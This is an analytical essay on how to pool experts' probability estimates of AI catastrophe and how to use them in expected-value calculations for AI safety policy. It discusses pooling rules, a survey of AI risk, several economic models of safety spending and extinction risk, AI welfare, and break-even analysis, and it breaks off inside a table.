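A game with two urns shows why other rules fail in this situation. In one urn 1% of the balls are red, and in the other 49% are. A fair coin toss decides which urn a ball is drawn from. Over many rounds, 25% of the balls drawn will be red, which is the mean of 1% and 49%. The geometric mean of odds gives 9%, and anyone who offered bets on red at that price would lose money.

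The experts' chances of being right don't have to be equal. Suppose the government doubts the expert who says 25% and gives her only a 6% chance of being right, dividing the rest evenly among the other four. The mean is still just above 2.9%, so the restriction is still best. The government has to be quite sure that she is wrong to reject it.

The mean also keeps probabilities consistent when someone divides an event into parts. Suppose two experts both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. One attributes 9.9 percentage points of this to people misusing AI and 0.1 to AI escaping human control, and the other does the reverse. If the analyst averages their answers for each cause, the total is still 10%. If the analyst applies logarithmic pooling to the three possibilities (misuse, loss of control and no catastrophe), the total chance of a catastrophe falls to 2.2%. With logarithmic pooling,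 a survey that splits the risk into causes can therefore give a much lower figure than one that asks about it as a whole.

The median has a similar flaw. If three experts divide 100 points among slow, moderate and rapid AI progress as 60/30/10, 10/60/30 and 30/10/60, the median for each scenario is 30, so the medians add up to only 90. For this reason, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* switches to averages on questions where the probabilities must add up to 100%.

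### Shared and separate evidence

Logarithmic pooling has the advantage of giving the same result whether shared evidence is applied before or after pooling. Suppose advanced AI systems fail an important safety test, and all five experts agree that this result is ten times more likely if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. By Bayes' theorem, each expert should multiply their odds by ten. The mean of their new probabilities is 24%, but applying the same evidence to the old mean of 6.2% gives 40%. Pooling by the geometric mean of odds gives 6.6% in either order. A pooling rule for which the order never matters is called externally Bayesian.

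*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends logarithmic pooling for experts who have reviewed the same evidence, partly because the method is externally Bayesian. But a footnote defines external Bayesianity as meaning that the order in which an analyst combines the experts doesn't matter, which is a different property. The footnote's example is also wrong. Lohn claims that averaging experts A and B and then averaging the result with C gives a different answer from averaging A with C, averaging B with C, and then averaging those two results. Both methods give C half the weight and A and B a quarter each.

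In 1984 the statistician Christian Genest proved that no pooling rule can both be externally Bayesian and stay consistent when events are divided, unless it copies one expert and ignores the others. So an analyst has to give up one of these properties. External Bayesianity seems easier to give up, because the mean violates it only if the weights stay fixed. A government that treats the experts as rival hypotheses should update their weights as well as their estimates, giving more weight to those who had thought the failed test more likely. The weight of the expert who said 25% then rises from 20% to 42%, and the weighted mean of the updated estimates is 40%, the same as when the analyst pools first.

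Extremising suits experts who have separate information. Lohn considers two experts who put the probability of a catastrophe at 15% and 20%. If their evidence is independent, the combined probability is 4.2%, lower than either estimate, because each expert has found different reasons to think a catastrophe unlikely. This figure comes from multiplying their odds (0.176 × 0.25 = 0.044) and converting the result back to a probability.

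That calculation assumes that both experts started from a probability of 50% before they looked at their evidence. If they started from 1%, answers of 15% and 20% mean that each has found strong evidence *for* a catastrophe, and the combined probability is 81%. A better formula for extremising therefore includes the odds *O*₀ from which the experts started:

$$O = O_0\left(\frac{G}{O_0}\right)^{a}$$

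Here *G* is the geometric mean of the experts' odds. The exponent *a* is 1 if they all have the same evidence and *n* if their evidence is completely separate. For the panel of five with *a* = 2, a starting probability of 50% gives the 0.005% in the table. A starting probability of 0.1% gives 4.8%, and the best option changes from doing nothing to imposing the restriction.

Nobody knows the right starting probability for an AI catastrophe, so extremising is hard to defend here. The case for it is weaker still when the experts have all read the same papers and blog posts. It would be stronger for a panel of, say, a virologist, a computer security specialist and a diplomat, each of whom knew things the others didn't.

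### Comparisons on questions with known answers

Researchers have compared pooling rules on questions whose outcomes are known. In *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model* (2014), Satopää, Baron and colleagues found that an extremised geometric mean of odds was more accurate than several widely used rules at pooling forecasts from more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. Jaime Sevilla, who directs the research institute Epoch AI, has pointed to two large comparisons in which the geometric mean of odds beat both the mean and the median. He recommends it as the default for pooling people's all-things-considered opinions, but prefers the mean for combining models with mutually exclusive assumptions.

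AI experts fall between these two cases. A researcher who says 25% and one who says 0.01% have usually heard each other's arguments, so their answers are all-things-considered opinions. But they also hold incompatible views of how the world works, much like two rival models.

The comparisons also provide little evidence about rare events. If the true risk is 0.70%, using 6.2% instead adds only about 0.003 to the expected Brier score, a difference that would be easy to miss across 69 questions. But in the three-option example, the same error leads the government to choose the wrong policy.

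### Uncertainty within and between experts

A pooled probability also hides how unsure each expert is. For quantities, such as the share of work that people do with AI, LEAP asks experts for a low and a high estimate as well as a middle one. Averaging the experts' whole distributions gives a pooled distribution whose variance has two parts:

$$\text{total variance} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\mu_i - \bar\mu)^2$$

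The first sum measures the experts' individual uncertainty, where σ<sub>i</sub>² is the variance of expert *i*'s own distribution. The second measures their disagreement, based on how far each expert's mean μ<sub>i</sub> lies from the group's mean. In LEAP's first three surveys, individual uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variation and disagreement for 51%.

One question was about the share of US work hours in which people will use generative AI in 2030. The median expert's best guess was 18%, and the middle half of experts had best guesses between 9% and 30%. In the pooled distribution, which adds each expert's own uncertainty, the middle half ran from 7.3% to 34.6%.

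An analyst who used only the best guesses would leave out about half of the variation. This matters for expected utility when the loss grows faster than the quantity. If a cyberattack twice as large does four times the damage, an expert who thinks sizes 1 and 3 are equally likely expects more damage than one who is sure the size will be 2. For a yes-or-no event, an expert's uncertainty about her own probability estimate makes no difference, because only the mean of her range enters the calculation.

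Disagreement between experts is still worth reporting for yes-or-no events, because readers may want to pool the answers differently. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* offers a simple format. It reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations would be feasible by 2048, and that the middle half gave answers between 1% and 60%.

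### One survey, from 1.6% to 23%

The essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a 2022 contest, shows how much a published estimate can depend on the pooling rule. Its author surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves experts to some degree. Assuming that someone invents artificial general intelligence (AGI), respondents directly estimated the probability that it escapes control and causes a catastrophe. They also estimated the probability of each of six steps leading to that outcome, which the author adapted from a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Average answers for the steps ranged from 57% (AI gains enough power to disempower humanity permanently) to 97% (there are strong incentives to build AGI). Multiplying the six averages gives 18.7%, while the average direct estimate was 23.2%.

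The essay's headline figure, 1.6%, is the geometric mean of odds of 5,000 forecasts. To produce each forecast, a computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplied the six answers. About half of the forecasts were below 3%, because a single low answer is enough to make the product small, and a high answer cannot make up for it.

The author later gave readers enough figures to separate the effect of the pooling rule from the effect of mixing different people's answers:

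| How the six answers are combined | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each respondent's own answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers mixed at random between respondents | 9.7% | 1.6% |

Mixing the answers nearly halves the mean. Replacing the mean with the geometric mean of odds divides the estimate by at least six, so the pooling rule accounts for most of the drop. If these figures applied to the three-option example, the restriction would come out best under both means and the programme under both geometric means.

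The order of pooling and multiplying also matters. Pooling the estimates for each of the six steps and then multiplying the results gives 18.7%, whereas multiplying each person's six estimates and then pooling the products gives 1.6%. Both calculations pool by taking the geometric mean of odds, and they use nearly the same data.

Several readers objected to the headline figure of 1.6%. The essay describes its results as a distribution of worlds we might live in, with a 7.6% chance of a world where the risk is above 35%. One reader pointed out that those worlds alone add at least 0.076 × 0.35, or about 2.7 percentage points, to the overall probability, which is already more than 1.6%. This objection is decisive if the simulated forecasts represent the chances of living in different worlds, because the overall probability must then be their mean.

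Another reader objected to the random mixing. In that reader's example, one person gives 10% for each of six steps and another gives 99%. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, with a mean of 47%. Mixing their answers step by step lowers the mean to 2.6%, because most of the mixed forecasts combine several 10% answers with several 99% answers, a combination that neither person believes. The author replied that answers to different steps were only weakly correlated in the survey. In the table, keeping each person's answers together nearly doubles the mean, which suggests that even this weak correlation matters.

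The low figure also depended on a few very low answers. Removing the highest and lowest 10% of answers for each step raised the geometric mean of odds to about 7%.

The author borrowed the simulation from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why we see no alien civilisations. It works well there because the paper estimates the probability that there are none. If a coin toss decided whether the universe contains ten billion other civilisations or none, the average would be five billion, but there would still be a 50% chance of none. In the AI essay, the simulated quantity is a probability of catastrophe, and an expected-utility calculation needs its mean. The essay's author considered the spread of the results more important than the choice of average, and argued that funders should try to find out whether the risk is high or low before building expensive defences.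 That advice is sound and doesn't depend on the 1.6% figure.

The same problem arises when analysts pool estimates of a risk and of a policy's effect on it separately. Of the two experts on the licensing law, one gave a 50% risk and expected the law to change nothing, while the other gave a 1% risk and expected the law to halve it. Their mean risk is 25.5%, and the mean share of the risk they expect the law to remove is 25%. Multiplying these gives a reduction of 6.4 percentage points. But the experts expect reductions of 0 and 0.5 points, which average 0.25. The analyst should therefore calculate the policy effect for each expert first and then pool the results, since the other method overstates the law's benefit by a factor of about 25.

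### Combining beliefs with values

People also disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be and how much economic growth they would give up to avoid one. A group could pool its members' probabilities by one rule and, separately, their utilities by another, then choose the option with the highest expected utility. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values* (1979), Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser showed that any such method meeting some mild further conditions will either let a single member dictate the result or sometimes choose one option when every member prefers another.

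In the usual illustration, two men considering a duel are each 90% sure of winning. Each assigns a utility of 10 to winning, −50 to losing and 0 to calling the duel off. The duel has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 for each man, so both want to fight. But one will win and the other will lose, so their utilities will add up to −40 whoever wins. A group that decides by adding up their utilities will therefore call off a duel that both men want, whatever probability it gives each of winning.

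The philosopher Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity". The two men agree to duel only because they disagree about the facts. At least one of them must be badly wrong, so their agreement is a poor reason to hold the duel.

AI policy can produce spurious unanimity too. Suppose a bill would move all advanced AI development into a state laboratory. Ann wants AI progress to slow down and is 80% sure the laboratory would slow it. Bob wants progress to speed up and is 80% sure the laboratory would speed it up. If each assigns a utility of 10 to getting the pace they want and −10 to getting the opposite, each expects a gain of 6 from the bill. But one of them will gain 10 and the other will lose 10. If the taxes to fund the bill lower each person's utility by even 1, the bill leaves them worse off in total, although both still expect to gain from it.

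Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler offered a partial solution in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (2004). They require the group to follow a unanimous preference only when the options depend on events to which all members give the same probabilities. The duel doesn't meet this condition, so the group is free to call it off. They proved that this weaker requirement still forces the group's utility to be a weighted sum of the members' utilities and its probability to be a weighted average of their probabilities. This is another argument for linear pooling, though the theorem doesn't determine how much weight each person should get.

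The repair is only partial because people can also agree on a probability for bad reasons. Suppose two experts start from a risk of 0.1%, each finds a different warning sign, and each arrives at 1%. If they shared what they knew and the signs were independent, both would estimate about 9%. Linear pooling would still give 1%, because it leaves out what each could have learned from the other. Experts should therefore exchange evidence before anyone pools their answers.

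Many governments would prefer to take the probabilities from experts and the values from citizens. This avoids Hylland and Zeckhauser's impossibility result by giving citizens no say over the probabilities, but it means the government must sometimes overrule every citizen. In the three-option example, if every citizen believes the risk is 10%, they will all want the restriction, but a government using a pooled expert estimate of 0.70% will choose the programme.

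The government can defend this choice if citizens would accept the experts' figure once they understood where it came from. That defence is weak when the experts disagree as much as these five do, because the 0.70% then depends as much on the pooling rule as on what the experts know. Citizens could reasonably ask why the government didn't use the mean, which would have led to the restriction they wanted.

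If the work is divided this way, a government should ask experts to estimate the risk with and without the policy. This keeps their values out of the answer, provided they report what they believe. If it instead asks whether they support a restriction, their answers will mix beliefs about AI with personal views on growth, freedom and future generations, and nobody can separate the two afterwards. Two experts may both support a restriction for reasons as opposed as Ann's and Bob's.

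Analysts also need to combine citizens' values, which requires putting their utilities on a common scale. One way is to assign a dollar value to each death prevented. Suppose half the citizens accept the $340 trillion loss in the example, while the other half put it ten times higher because they also count future generations. The average loss is then $1,870 trillion, and the restriction is the best option if the risk is above about 0.53%. The mean, median and geometric mean of odds for the panel of five are all above that threshold.

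## Calculating the expected value of a policy

A government can use a pooled probability and a value for each outcome to work out whether a policy is worth its cost. Economists and philosophers have published several such calculations for AI risk, using official values of life and real budgets instead of the invented figures in the three-option example. These researchers usually cite experts' estimates of the risk, but their results depend more on numbers they chose themselves, especially how much a given amount of money reduces the risk.

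### A $400 billion budget for the United States

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley ask whether the US government should spend $400 billion over ten years on measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They count only American deaths and leave out the value of the far future because they want an argument that most voters could accept.

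Shulman and Thornley take their risk estimates mainly from Ord, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics, and the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5%. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk stays constant. They assume that any of these disasters would kill at least 5 billion of the world's roughly 9 billion people. An average American then has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

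The benefit of the measures is

$$\text{benefit} = \frac{\Delta p \times \tfrac{5}{9} \times N \times V}{(1+r)^{10}}$$

where Δ*p* is the fall in the probability of a catastrophe, *N* is the US population (330 million) and *V* is the value of a statistical life. The discount rate *r* makes a benefit ten years away count for less than one today.

Shulman and Thornley first use cautious values: a risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points, $7 million per life and a 7% discount rate. With these values, the measures save an expected 181,500 American lives, worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting, which is well above the cost. About 80% of the life-years saved belong to Americans alive in 2025, and their share of the benefit, $517 billion, also exceeds the cost. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more likely. With that reduction, $11.8 million per life and a 3%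 discount rate, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

The only probability in this formula is Δ*p*, which is Shulman and Thornley's own judgement, not one of Ord's estimates. Ord's figures make it look plausible, because a reduction of 0.1 percentage points would remove only about 5% of the 1.85% risk. Shulman and Thornley defend their judgement by asking the reader to imagine many worlds that differ in everything we are unsure about, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one world in 1,000. This makes the claim easier to picture but isn't evidence for it.

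The case is much stronger for pandemics than for AI. Of the roughly $320 billion in itemised costs, about $300 billion is for pandemic measures and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that severe have occurred about once a century. Cutting the yearly risk from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures cost. This calculation uses an observed frequency, so it doesn't require a forecast of an unprecedented event.

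There is no historical frequency for AI catastrophes. Under the cautious assumptions, $10 billion of AI spending pays for itself if it lowers the risk of catastrophe this decade by about 1 in 65,000. A reduction of that size seems easy to achieve if the risk is anywhere near Ord's estimate, but it is impossible if the total risk is one in a million.

### How much of GDP to spend on AI safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks what share of national income should go to reducing the risk of extinction from AI. He starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, in which the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person (about $85,000).

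In his model, a typical person divides her income between consumption *c* and spending on safety *x*. Extinction either happens at the end of the period or never. She should spend until

$$u'(c) = -\delta'(x)\,\beta V$$

where δ(*x*) is the extinction risk after she spends *x*, and β*V* is the discounted value of the rest of her life. The left side is the utility she loses by consuming one dollar less. The right side is the expected utility she gains because that dollar lowers the risk.

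To solve this, Jones needs a formula for how the risk falls with spending. If total spending over the period equals *Y* years of GDP, his formula amounts to

$$\delta = \delta_0\left[(1-\varphi) + \varphi\,(1-\xi)^{Y}\right]$$

Here are the main inputs:

| Input | Baseline | Range in simulations | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending, δ₀ | 1% | 0–2% | Jones's choice |
| Share of the risk that money can remove, φ | 50% | 0–100% | Jones's choice |
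| Fraction of that share removed by one year's GDP, ξ | 50% | 0–99% | Jones's choice |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million | US government practice |
| Length of the period | 10 years | 5–20 years | Jones's choice |

Jones cites the survey by Grace and colleagues to show that experts take the risk from AI seriously, but he doesn't use its medians of 5% and 10%. With his baseline inputs, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations with random inputs, optimal spending averages 8.1% of GDP, although in a third of them it is zero. If people also care about one future generation as large as the present one, optimal spending with the baseline inputs rises to 29.5% of GDP.

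These results are inconsistent with the value of life used to calculate them. Spending 15.8% of $85,000 each year for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. It lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The model's recommended spending is therefore four times the value of the benefit.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of time units in the March 2025 version of the paper. Ten years of spending reduce the risk, but only one year of lost consumption is counted as the cost. If the cost covers all ten years, the first dollar spent on safety buys about 42 cents of benefit, so the best amount to spend at the baseline risk of 1% is zero. Using a survey median of 5% instead raises the best amount to about 8% of GDP a year, so the choice between the two estimates determines whether any spending is worthwhile in the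 corrected model. Keeping the risk at 1% but adding the future generation gives about 2.7%.

Jones's result also depends on ξ, for which there is hardly any evidence. Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion is about 1.4% of one year's US GDP. With Jones's baseline, that much money would lower the risk by about 0.005 percentage points, while Shulman and Thornley expect at least 0.1 points, or at least twenty times as much. Their spending would also address pandemics and nuclear war, which may explain part of the gap. But neither paper derives its figure from a measured effect of past spending. The first billions spent on a neglected problem probably achieve more than later ones. Jones's formula makes little allowance for this, since each additional year's GDP removes the same fraction of the remaining removable risk. His conclusion that governments should spend much more could therefore be right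 even though his baseline doesn't support it. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that Jones says he can't give the exact right number.

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, raised other objections in his slides for a 2025 National Bureau of Economic Research discussion of the paper, *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* He questions the comparison with COVID-19, where the deaths and the cost of preventing them were fairly clear. He suggests climate change as another comparison. Its trends are more predictable than AI risk's, and the United States spends about 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP on it.

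Lashkari also lists biases that may affect the AI survey, such as framing and overconfidence. These biases would weaken Jones's motivation more than his calculation, since he set the 1% himself. A more damaging objection is that safety spending may not be separable from AI development, because most proposals for reducing the risk would also change how fast companies build AI or what they build. Jones's model treats AI's growth as fixed, so it leaves out the benefits that such a policy would delay. It also leaves out catastrophes in which nobody dies, such as mass unemployment or an extreme concentration of power.

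### Growth against the risk of extinction

Jones had put growth at the centre of an earlier model. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines that people can run a powerful AI for as many years as they like. Each year of use raises consumption by a rate *g* and carries a chance δ of human extinction. They should stop when

$$\frac{u(c)}{u'(c)\,c} = \frac{g}{\delta}$$

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000, so the ratio is about 6. It rises as people get richer, because they lose more by dying and gain less from extra money.

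Jones assumes growth of 10% a year and an extinction risk of 1% a year, a figure he calls "completely made up". The right side is then 10, so people should run the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How long that takes depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value:

| Curvature γ | Years of AI use | Consumption grows by a factor of | Total chance of extinction |
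|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, and people accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. When γ is 2, utility in Jones's units is 6 today and could never exceed 7, even with infinite consumption, so nobody should accept more than a one-in-seven chance of extinction for any amount of wealth.

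The result is also sensitive to the annual risk. If the risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right side falls to 5, which is below 6, so people should not use the AI at all, whichever of the three values γ takes. An expert who can't tell 1% from 2% therefore can't use the model to choose between forty years of AI and none when γ is 1.

The evidence on curvature is disputed too. Lashkari cites studies of how the value of a statistical life rises with income, which imply a γ of roughly 0.3 to 0.8, lower than any value in the table. With a γ of 0.5 and the same growth and risk, expected utility keeps rising the longer the AI runs, so the best policy in the model is to run it forever, which is absurd because extinction would then be certain. People's choices between slightly safer jobs and slightly better pay may be a poor guide to how to value a 55-fold increase in wealth.

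Jones finds an important exception to the caution that comes with high curvature. If AI also cures diseases and lengthens lives, people may reasonably accept a large risk of extinction, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption. Ignoring discounting, someone with 40 years left to live would break even on a 50% risk of immediate death if surviving meant living 80 more years. This argument is strongest for people alive today and weaker for someone who cares mainly about later generations, since those generations could have had the same cures from a slower and safer programme.

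### The highest risk worth accepting

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask how high the probability of extinction could be before a planner who cares about everyone's welfare would prefer to have no transformative AI (AI that can do all valuable work better than people).

Without an AI takeover of society's main decisions, consumption grows by 1.75% a year. With a takeover, it grows much faster if the AI shares human goals, and everyone dies at once if it doesn't. The planner is indifferent when

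$$W_0 = (1-p)\,W_A$$

where *W*₀ is total discounted welfare without the takeover and *W<sub>A</sub>* is total discounted welfare after a successful one. Growiec and Prettner also consider a version in which extinction is certain but comes later. With growth of 30% a year after the takeover and a discount rate of 3%, they find:

| Curvature | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date of certain extinction |
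|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything below 100% | 20 years after takeover |
| 1 | 45% | 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years |

They prefer a curvature of 1.5, based on estimates of how individuals treat risk. Since many experts put the risk above 10%, they conclude that a planner would avoid transformative AI unless it were almost completely safe.

The 0.28% depends heavily on how bad death is in the model. Growiec and Prettner give a utility of zero to both death and life at the minimum consumption needed to survive. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum, as if someone who spends $47,000 a year could survive on one dollar a year. With a curvature of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption. Jones's figure, which comes from official values of life, is 6 years of consumption.

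For a curvature of 1.5, the highest acceptable probability is

$$p = 1 - \frac{\dfrac{1}{\rho} - \dfrac{1}{\sqrt{C_0}\,(\rho + g_0/2)}}{\dfrac{1}{\rho} - \dfrac{1}{\sqrt{C_0}\,(\rho + g_1/2)}}$$

where ρ is the discount rate, *g*₀ and *g*₁ are growth without and with the takeover, and *C*₀ is today's consumption as a multiple of the minimum. Setting *C*₀ to 47,000 gives 0.28%. Setting it to 16, which makes a year of life worth 6 years of consumption, gives about 16%. With that one change, the planner accepts a risk more than fifty times higher, and the answer falls in the middle of the range that experts dispute.

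Comparing either threshold with published estimates requires some care. Growiec and Prettner break the risk into four steps: transformative AI arrives (*p*₁), it takes over (*p*₂), and its goals are either wrong from the start (*p*₃) or go wrong later and cannot be corrected (*p*₄). The total is

$$p(\text{doom}) = p_1\,p_2\left[p_3 + (1-p_3)\,p_4\right]$$

They know of no survey that asks experts for these four probabilities, so they choose values that roughly reproduce well-known estimates. To match the superforecasters' 0.38%, for example, they set *p*₁ to 20% and the other three to 10%. The 0.28% threshold assumes that a takeover has happened, so it should be compared with the chance of doom after a takeover, which is 19% on these values, rather than with the superforecasters' overall 0.38%.

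Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much the planner would pay to remove the risk. With a curvature of 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This is the most that complete safety could be worth. Growiec and Prettner take such figures as proof that the world spends far too little on AI safety, but their model can't be used to estimate how much safety another billion dollars would buy, because it has no counterpart to Jones's ξ.

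### Future people, lost growth and delay

The four calculations leave out different things, which is one reason their answers are hard to compare:

| Calculation | Future people | Growth that safety would cost | Effect of safety spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| US prevention budget | Almost none | None | 0.1 points for $400 billion |
| Share of GDP for safety | None in the baseline | None | One year's GDP halves the removable risk |
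| Growth against extinction | All, discounted | 10% a year | Not modelled |
| Highest acceptable risk | All, discounted | 30% a year instead of 1.75% | Not modelled |

Giving more weight to future people can make a planner less cautious. In Growiec and Prettner's model with a curvature of 1, lowering the discount rate from 3% to 1% raises the acceptable risk of immediate extinction from 45% to 69%, because the planner cares more about distant generations, who will be enormously rich if AI goes well. When extinction is certain and only its date varies, the same change makes the planner more cautious, moving the earliest acceptable date from 42 to 85 years after the takeover.

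None of these models lets the planner build the same AI later, after more safety research, but Growiec and Prettner's equations can be used to calculate how much a delay must reduce the risk to be worthwhile. When the risk is small and the curvature is 1, postponing the takeover by a year is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 1.4 percentage points. When the curvature is 1.5, a reduction of about 0.01 points is enough. A government considering a pause would therefore want experts to estimate how much another year of safety research would lower the chance of extinction.

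In the forum post *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, Tom Houlden (2024) extended Jones's growth model to include pauses. In August 2025 he reported that a coding error had affected the table of optimal pauses, and that with the corrected code, some pause is best for certain inputs. Waiting may also reveal how dangerous the technology is. Lashkari notes that a model in which people decide only once leaves out this benefit.

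### Moral consideration for AI systems

Researchers can also ask experts how likely it is that AI systems will have subjective experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be such a system. A company or government could use the answers to decide how much to spend on the systems' welfare. The expected net benefit of a protective measure would be

$$p \times n \times w \times h - C$$

where *p* is the probability that the systems have experiences, *n* is the number of systems, *w* is how much the experiences of one system matter compared with a person's, *h* is the value of sparing one person a similar harm, and *C* is the cost.

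Suppose a company could spend $10 million a year to let its AI systems refuse tasks that seem to distress them. Experts put *p* at 10%, a million copies are running, and sparing a person the same distress would be worth $1,000. (These figures are invented.) If a copy's distress matters as much as a person's, the expected benefit is $100 million and the measure is clearly worthwhile, but if it matters a hundredth as much, the benefit is $1 million and the measure isn't worth the money. Doubling or halving the experts' 10% wouldn't change either conclusion.

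Almost everyone agrees that a human death is very bad, and official values of a life differ by a factor of two or three. People disagree much more about *w*. Some think that any being with experiences deserves consideration, others that it must be able to suffer, and others that having its own goals is enough, even without experience. People also disagree about how many systems to count, since a million copies of one model might be a million individuals or only one. Even the sign of the benefit is uncertain, because a system that has experiences may enjoy the tasks it appears to dislike.

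Governments estimate the value of a life from what people pay for safety, but nobody can estimate *w* that way because AI systems make no comparable purchases. If asked for a price, a system trained on human writing might give the answer a human would give, whether or not it felt anything.

Averaging over the rival values of *w* creates a further problem, because the result depends on the unit. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an hour of an AI system's suffering matters ten times as much as an hour of a person's, and a 50% chance that it matters a tenth as much. Measured in human hours, the AI's hour is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 5.05. Measured in AI hours, the person's hour is also worth 5.05, so each appears to matter about five times as much as the other. Dollars don't have this problem when everyone agrees what a dollar is worth, but here people disagree about how much an AI's hour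 matters relative to a person's.

One way around this is to set a threshold and give some basic protection to any system with, say, at least a 1-in-1,000 chance of having experiences. Experts' probability estimates would then determine which systems qualify, and nobody would need to agree on an exact *w*. But choosing the threshold is itself a value judgement, and the threshold doesn't determine whether the protection should cost $10,000 or $10 million.

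## Testing how far the result depends on the probability

The company deciding whether to let its AI systems refuse distressing tasks could double or halve the experts' 10% without changing its decision. This happens often, because a probability affects a policy's benefit differently from how it affects the choice of policy. With a risk reduction share *r*, a probability *p* and a loss *L*, the expected benefit is

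$$\text{benefit} = r\,p\,L$$

The expected benefit is proportional to *p*, but the best option changes only when *p* crosses a threshold. In the three-option example, raising the risk from 0.2% to 2% increases the safety programme's expected benefit from $68 billion to $680 billion but doesn't change the best option. Doubling the risk from 2% to 4% does change it.

### Reported estimates against the thresholds

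The table puts published estimates into the three-option example, where the programme costs $20 billion and is best between 0.059% and 2.9%.

| Median estimate | Probability | Programme's expected benefit | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, answering "1 in X" | 1 in 30 million | $1 million | Nothing new |
| LEAP experts, slow progress, by 2030 | 0.08% | $27 billion | Programme |
| XPT superforecasters, by 2100 | 0.38% | $129 billion | Programme |
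| LEAP experts, slow progress, by 2050 | 1% | $340 billion | Programme |
| Public, answering in percentages | 2% | $680 billion | Programme |
| XPT AI experts, by 2100 | 3% | $1.0 trillion | Restriction |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress, by 2050 | 5% | $1.7 trillion | Restriction |
| AI Impacts survey, 2024 | 10% | $3.4 trillion | Restriction |

The largest gap is between the public's two answers, which came from the same population and differed because of how the question was asked. The Forecasting Research Institute's two LEAP figures for 2050 differ by only a factor of five, but they lie on opposite sides of the upper threshold. A government that considered only slow and rapid progress possible should impose the restriction if it gave rapid progress more than about a 48% chance, since the overall risk would then exceed 2.9%.

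Every row uses the same $340 trillion loss, although the outcomes range from the death of a tenth of humanity to extinction, and the deadlines differ too. This can be seriously misleading. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that the 272 experts in the Delphi study estimated a 21% chance that cyberattacks and AI-assisted weapons will cause a catastrophe by 2030. With a $340 trillion loss, 21% would easily justify the restriction. But the study counts a million deaths as a catastrophe, which is a loss of $10 trillion at $10 million per death. The restriction would then prevent an expected loss of $630 billion, less than a third of its cost, and the programme would be the best option. The study also counts $100 billion in damage as a catastrophe. With a loss that small, the programme would prevent an expected loss of only $2.1 billion, and the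 government should do nothing new.

### Break-even analysis

An analyst can also start from the policy and work out how high the probability would have to be for it to pay. This is break-even analysis. The break-even probability of a policy that costs *C* is

$$p^* = \frac{C}{rL}$$

The 0.059% threshold for the programme comes from this formula. People who can't agree on an estimate of the risk may still agree that it is above 0.059%, and that is enough to prefer the programme to doing nothing.

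RAND's *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters* (2025), by Brian Jackson and David Frelinger, applies this reasoning to AI by exploring what must be true for the benefits of preventing, mitigating or responding to AI risks to justify the costs. Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) explains that the 2025 report used past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters to construct scenarios costing from millions of dollars to billions or more. All of these are far smaller than a national or global catastrophe.

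For incidents that can happen more than once, the analyst needs a break-even number of incidents instead of a probability. Suppose the $20 billion programme runs for ten years and prevents 10% of incidents of every size. If it had to pay for itself by preventing incidents of one size only, the expected number without the programme would have to be at least:

| Loss per incident | Break-even number in ten years |
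|---|---|
| $1 million | 200,000 |
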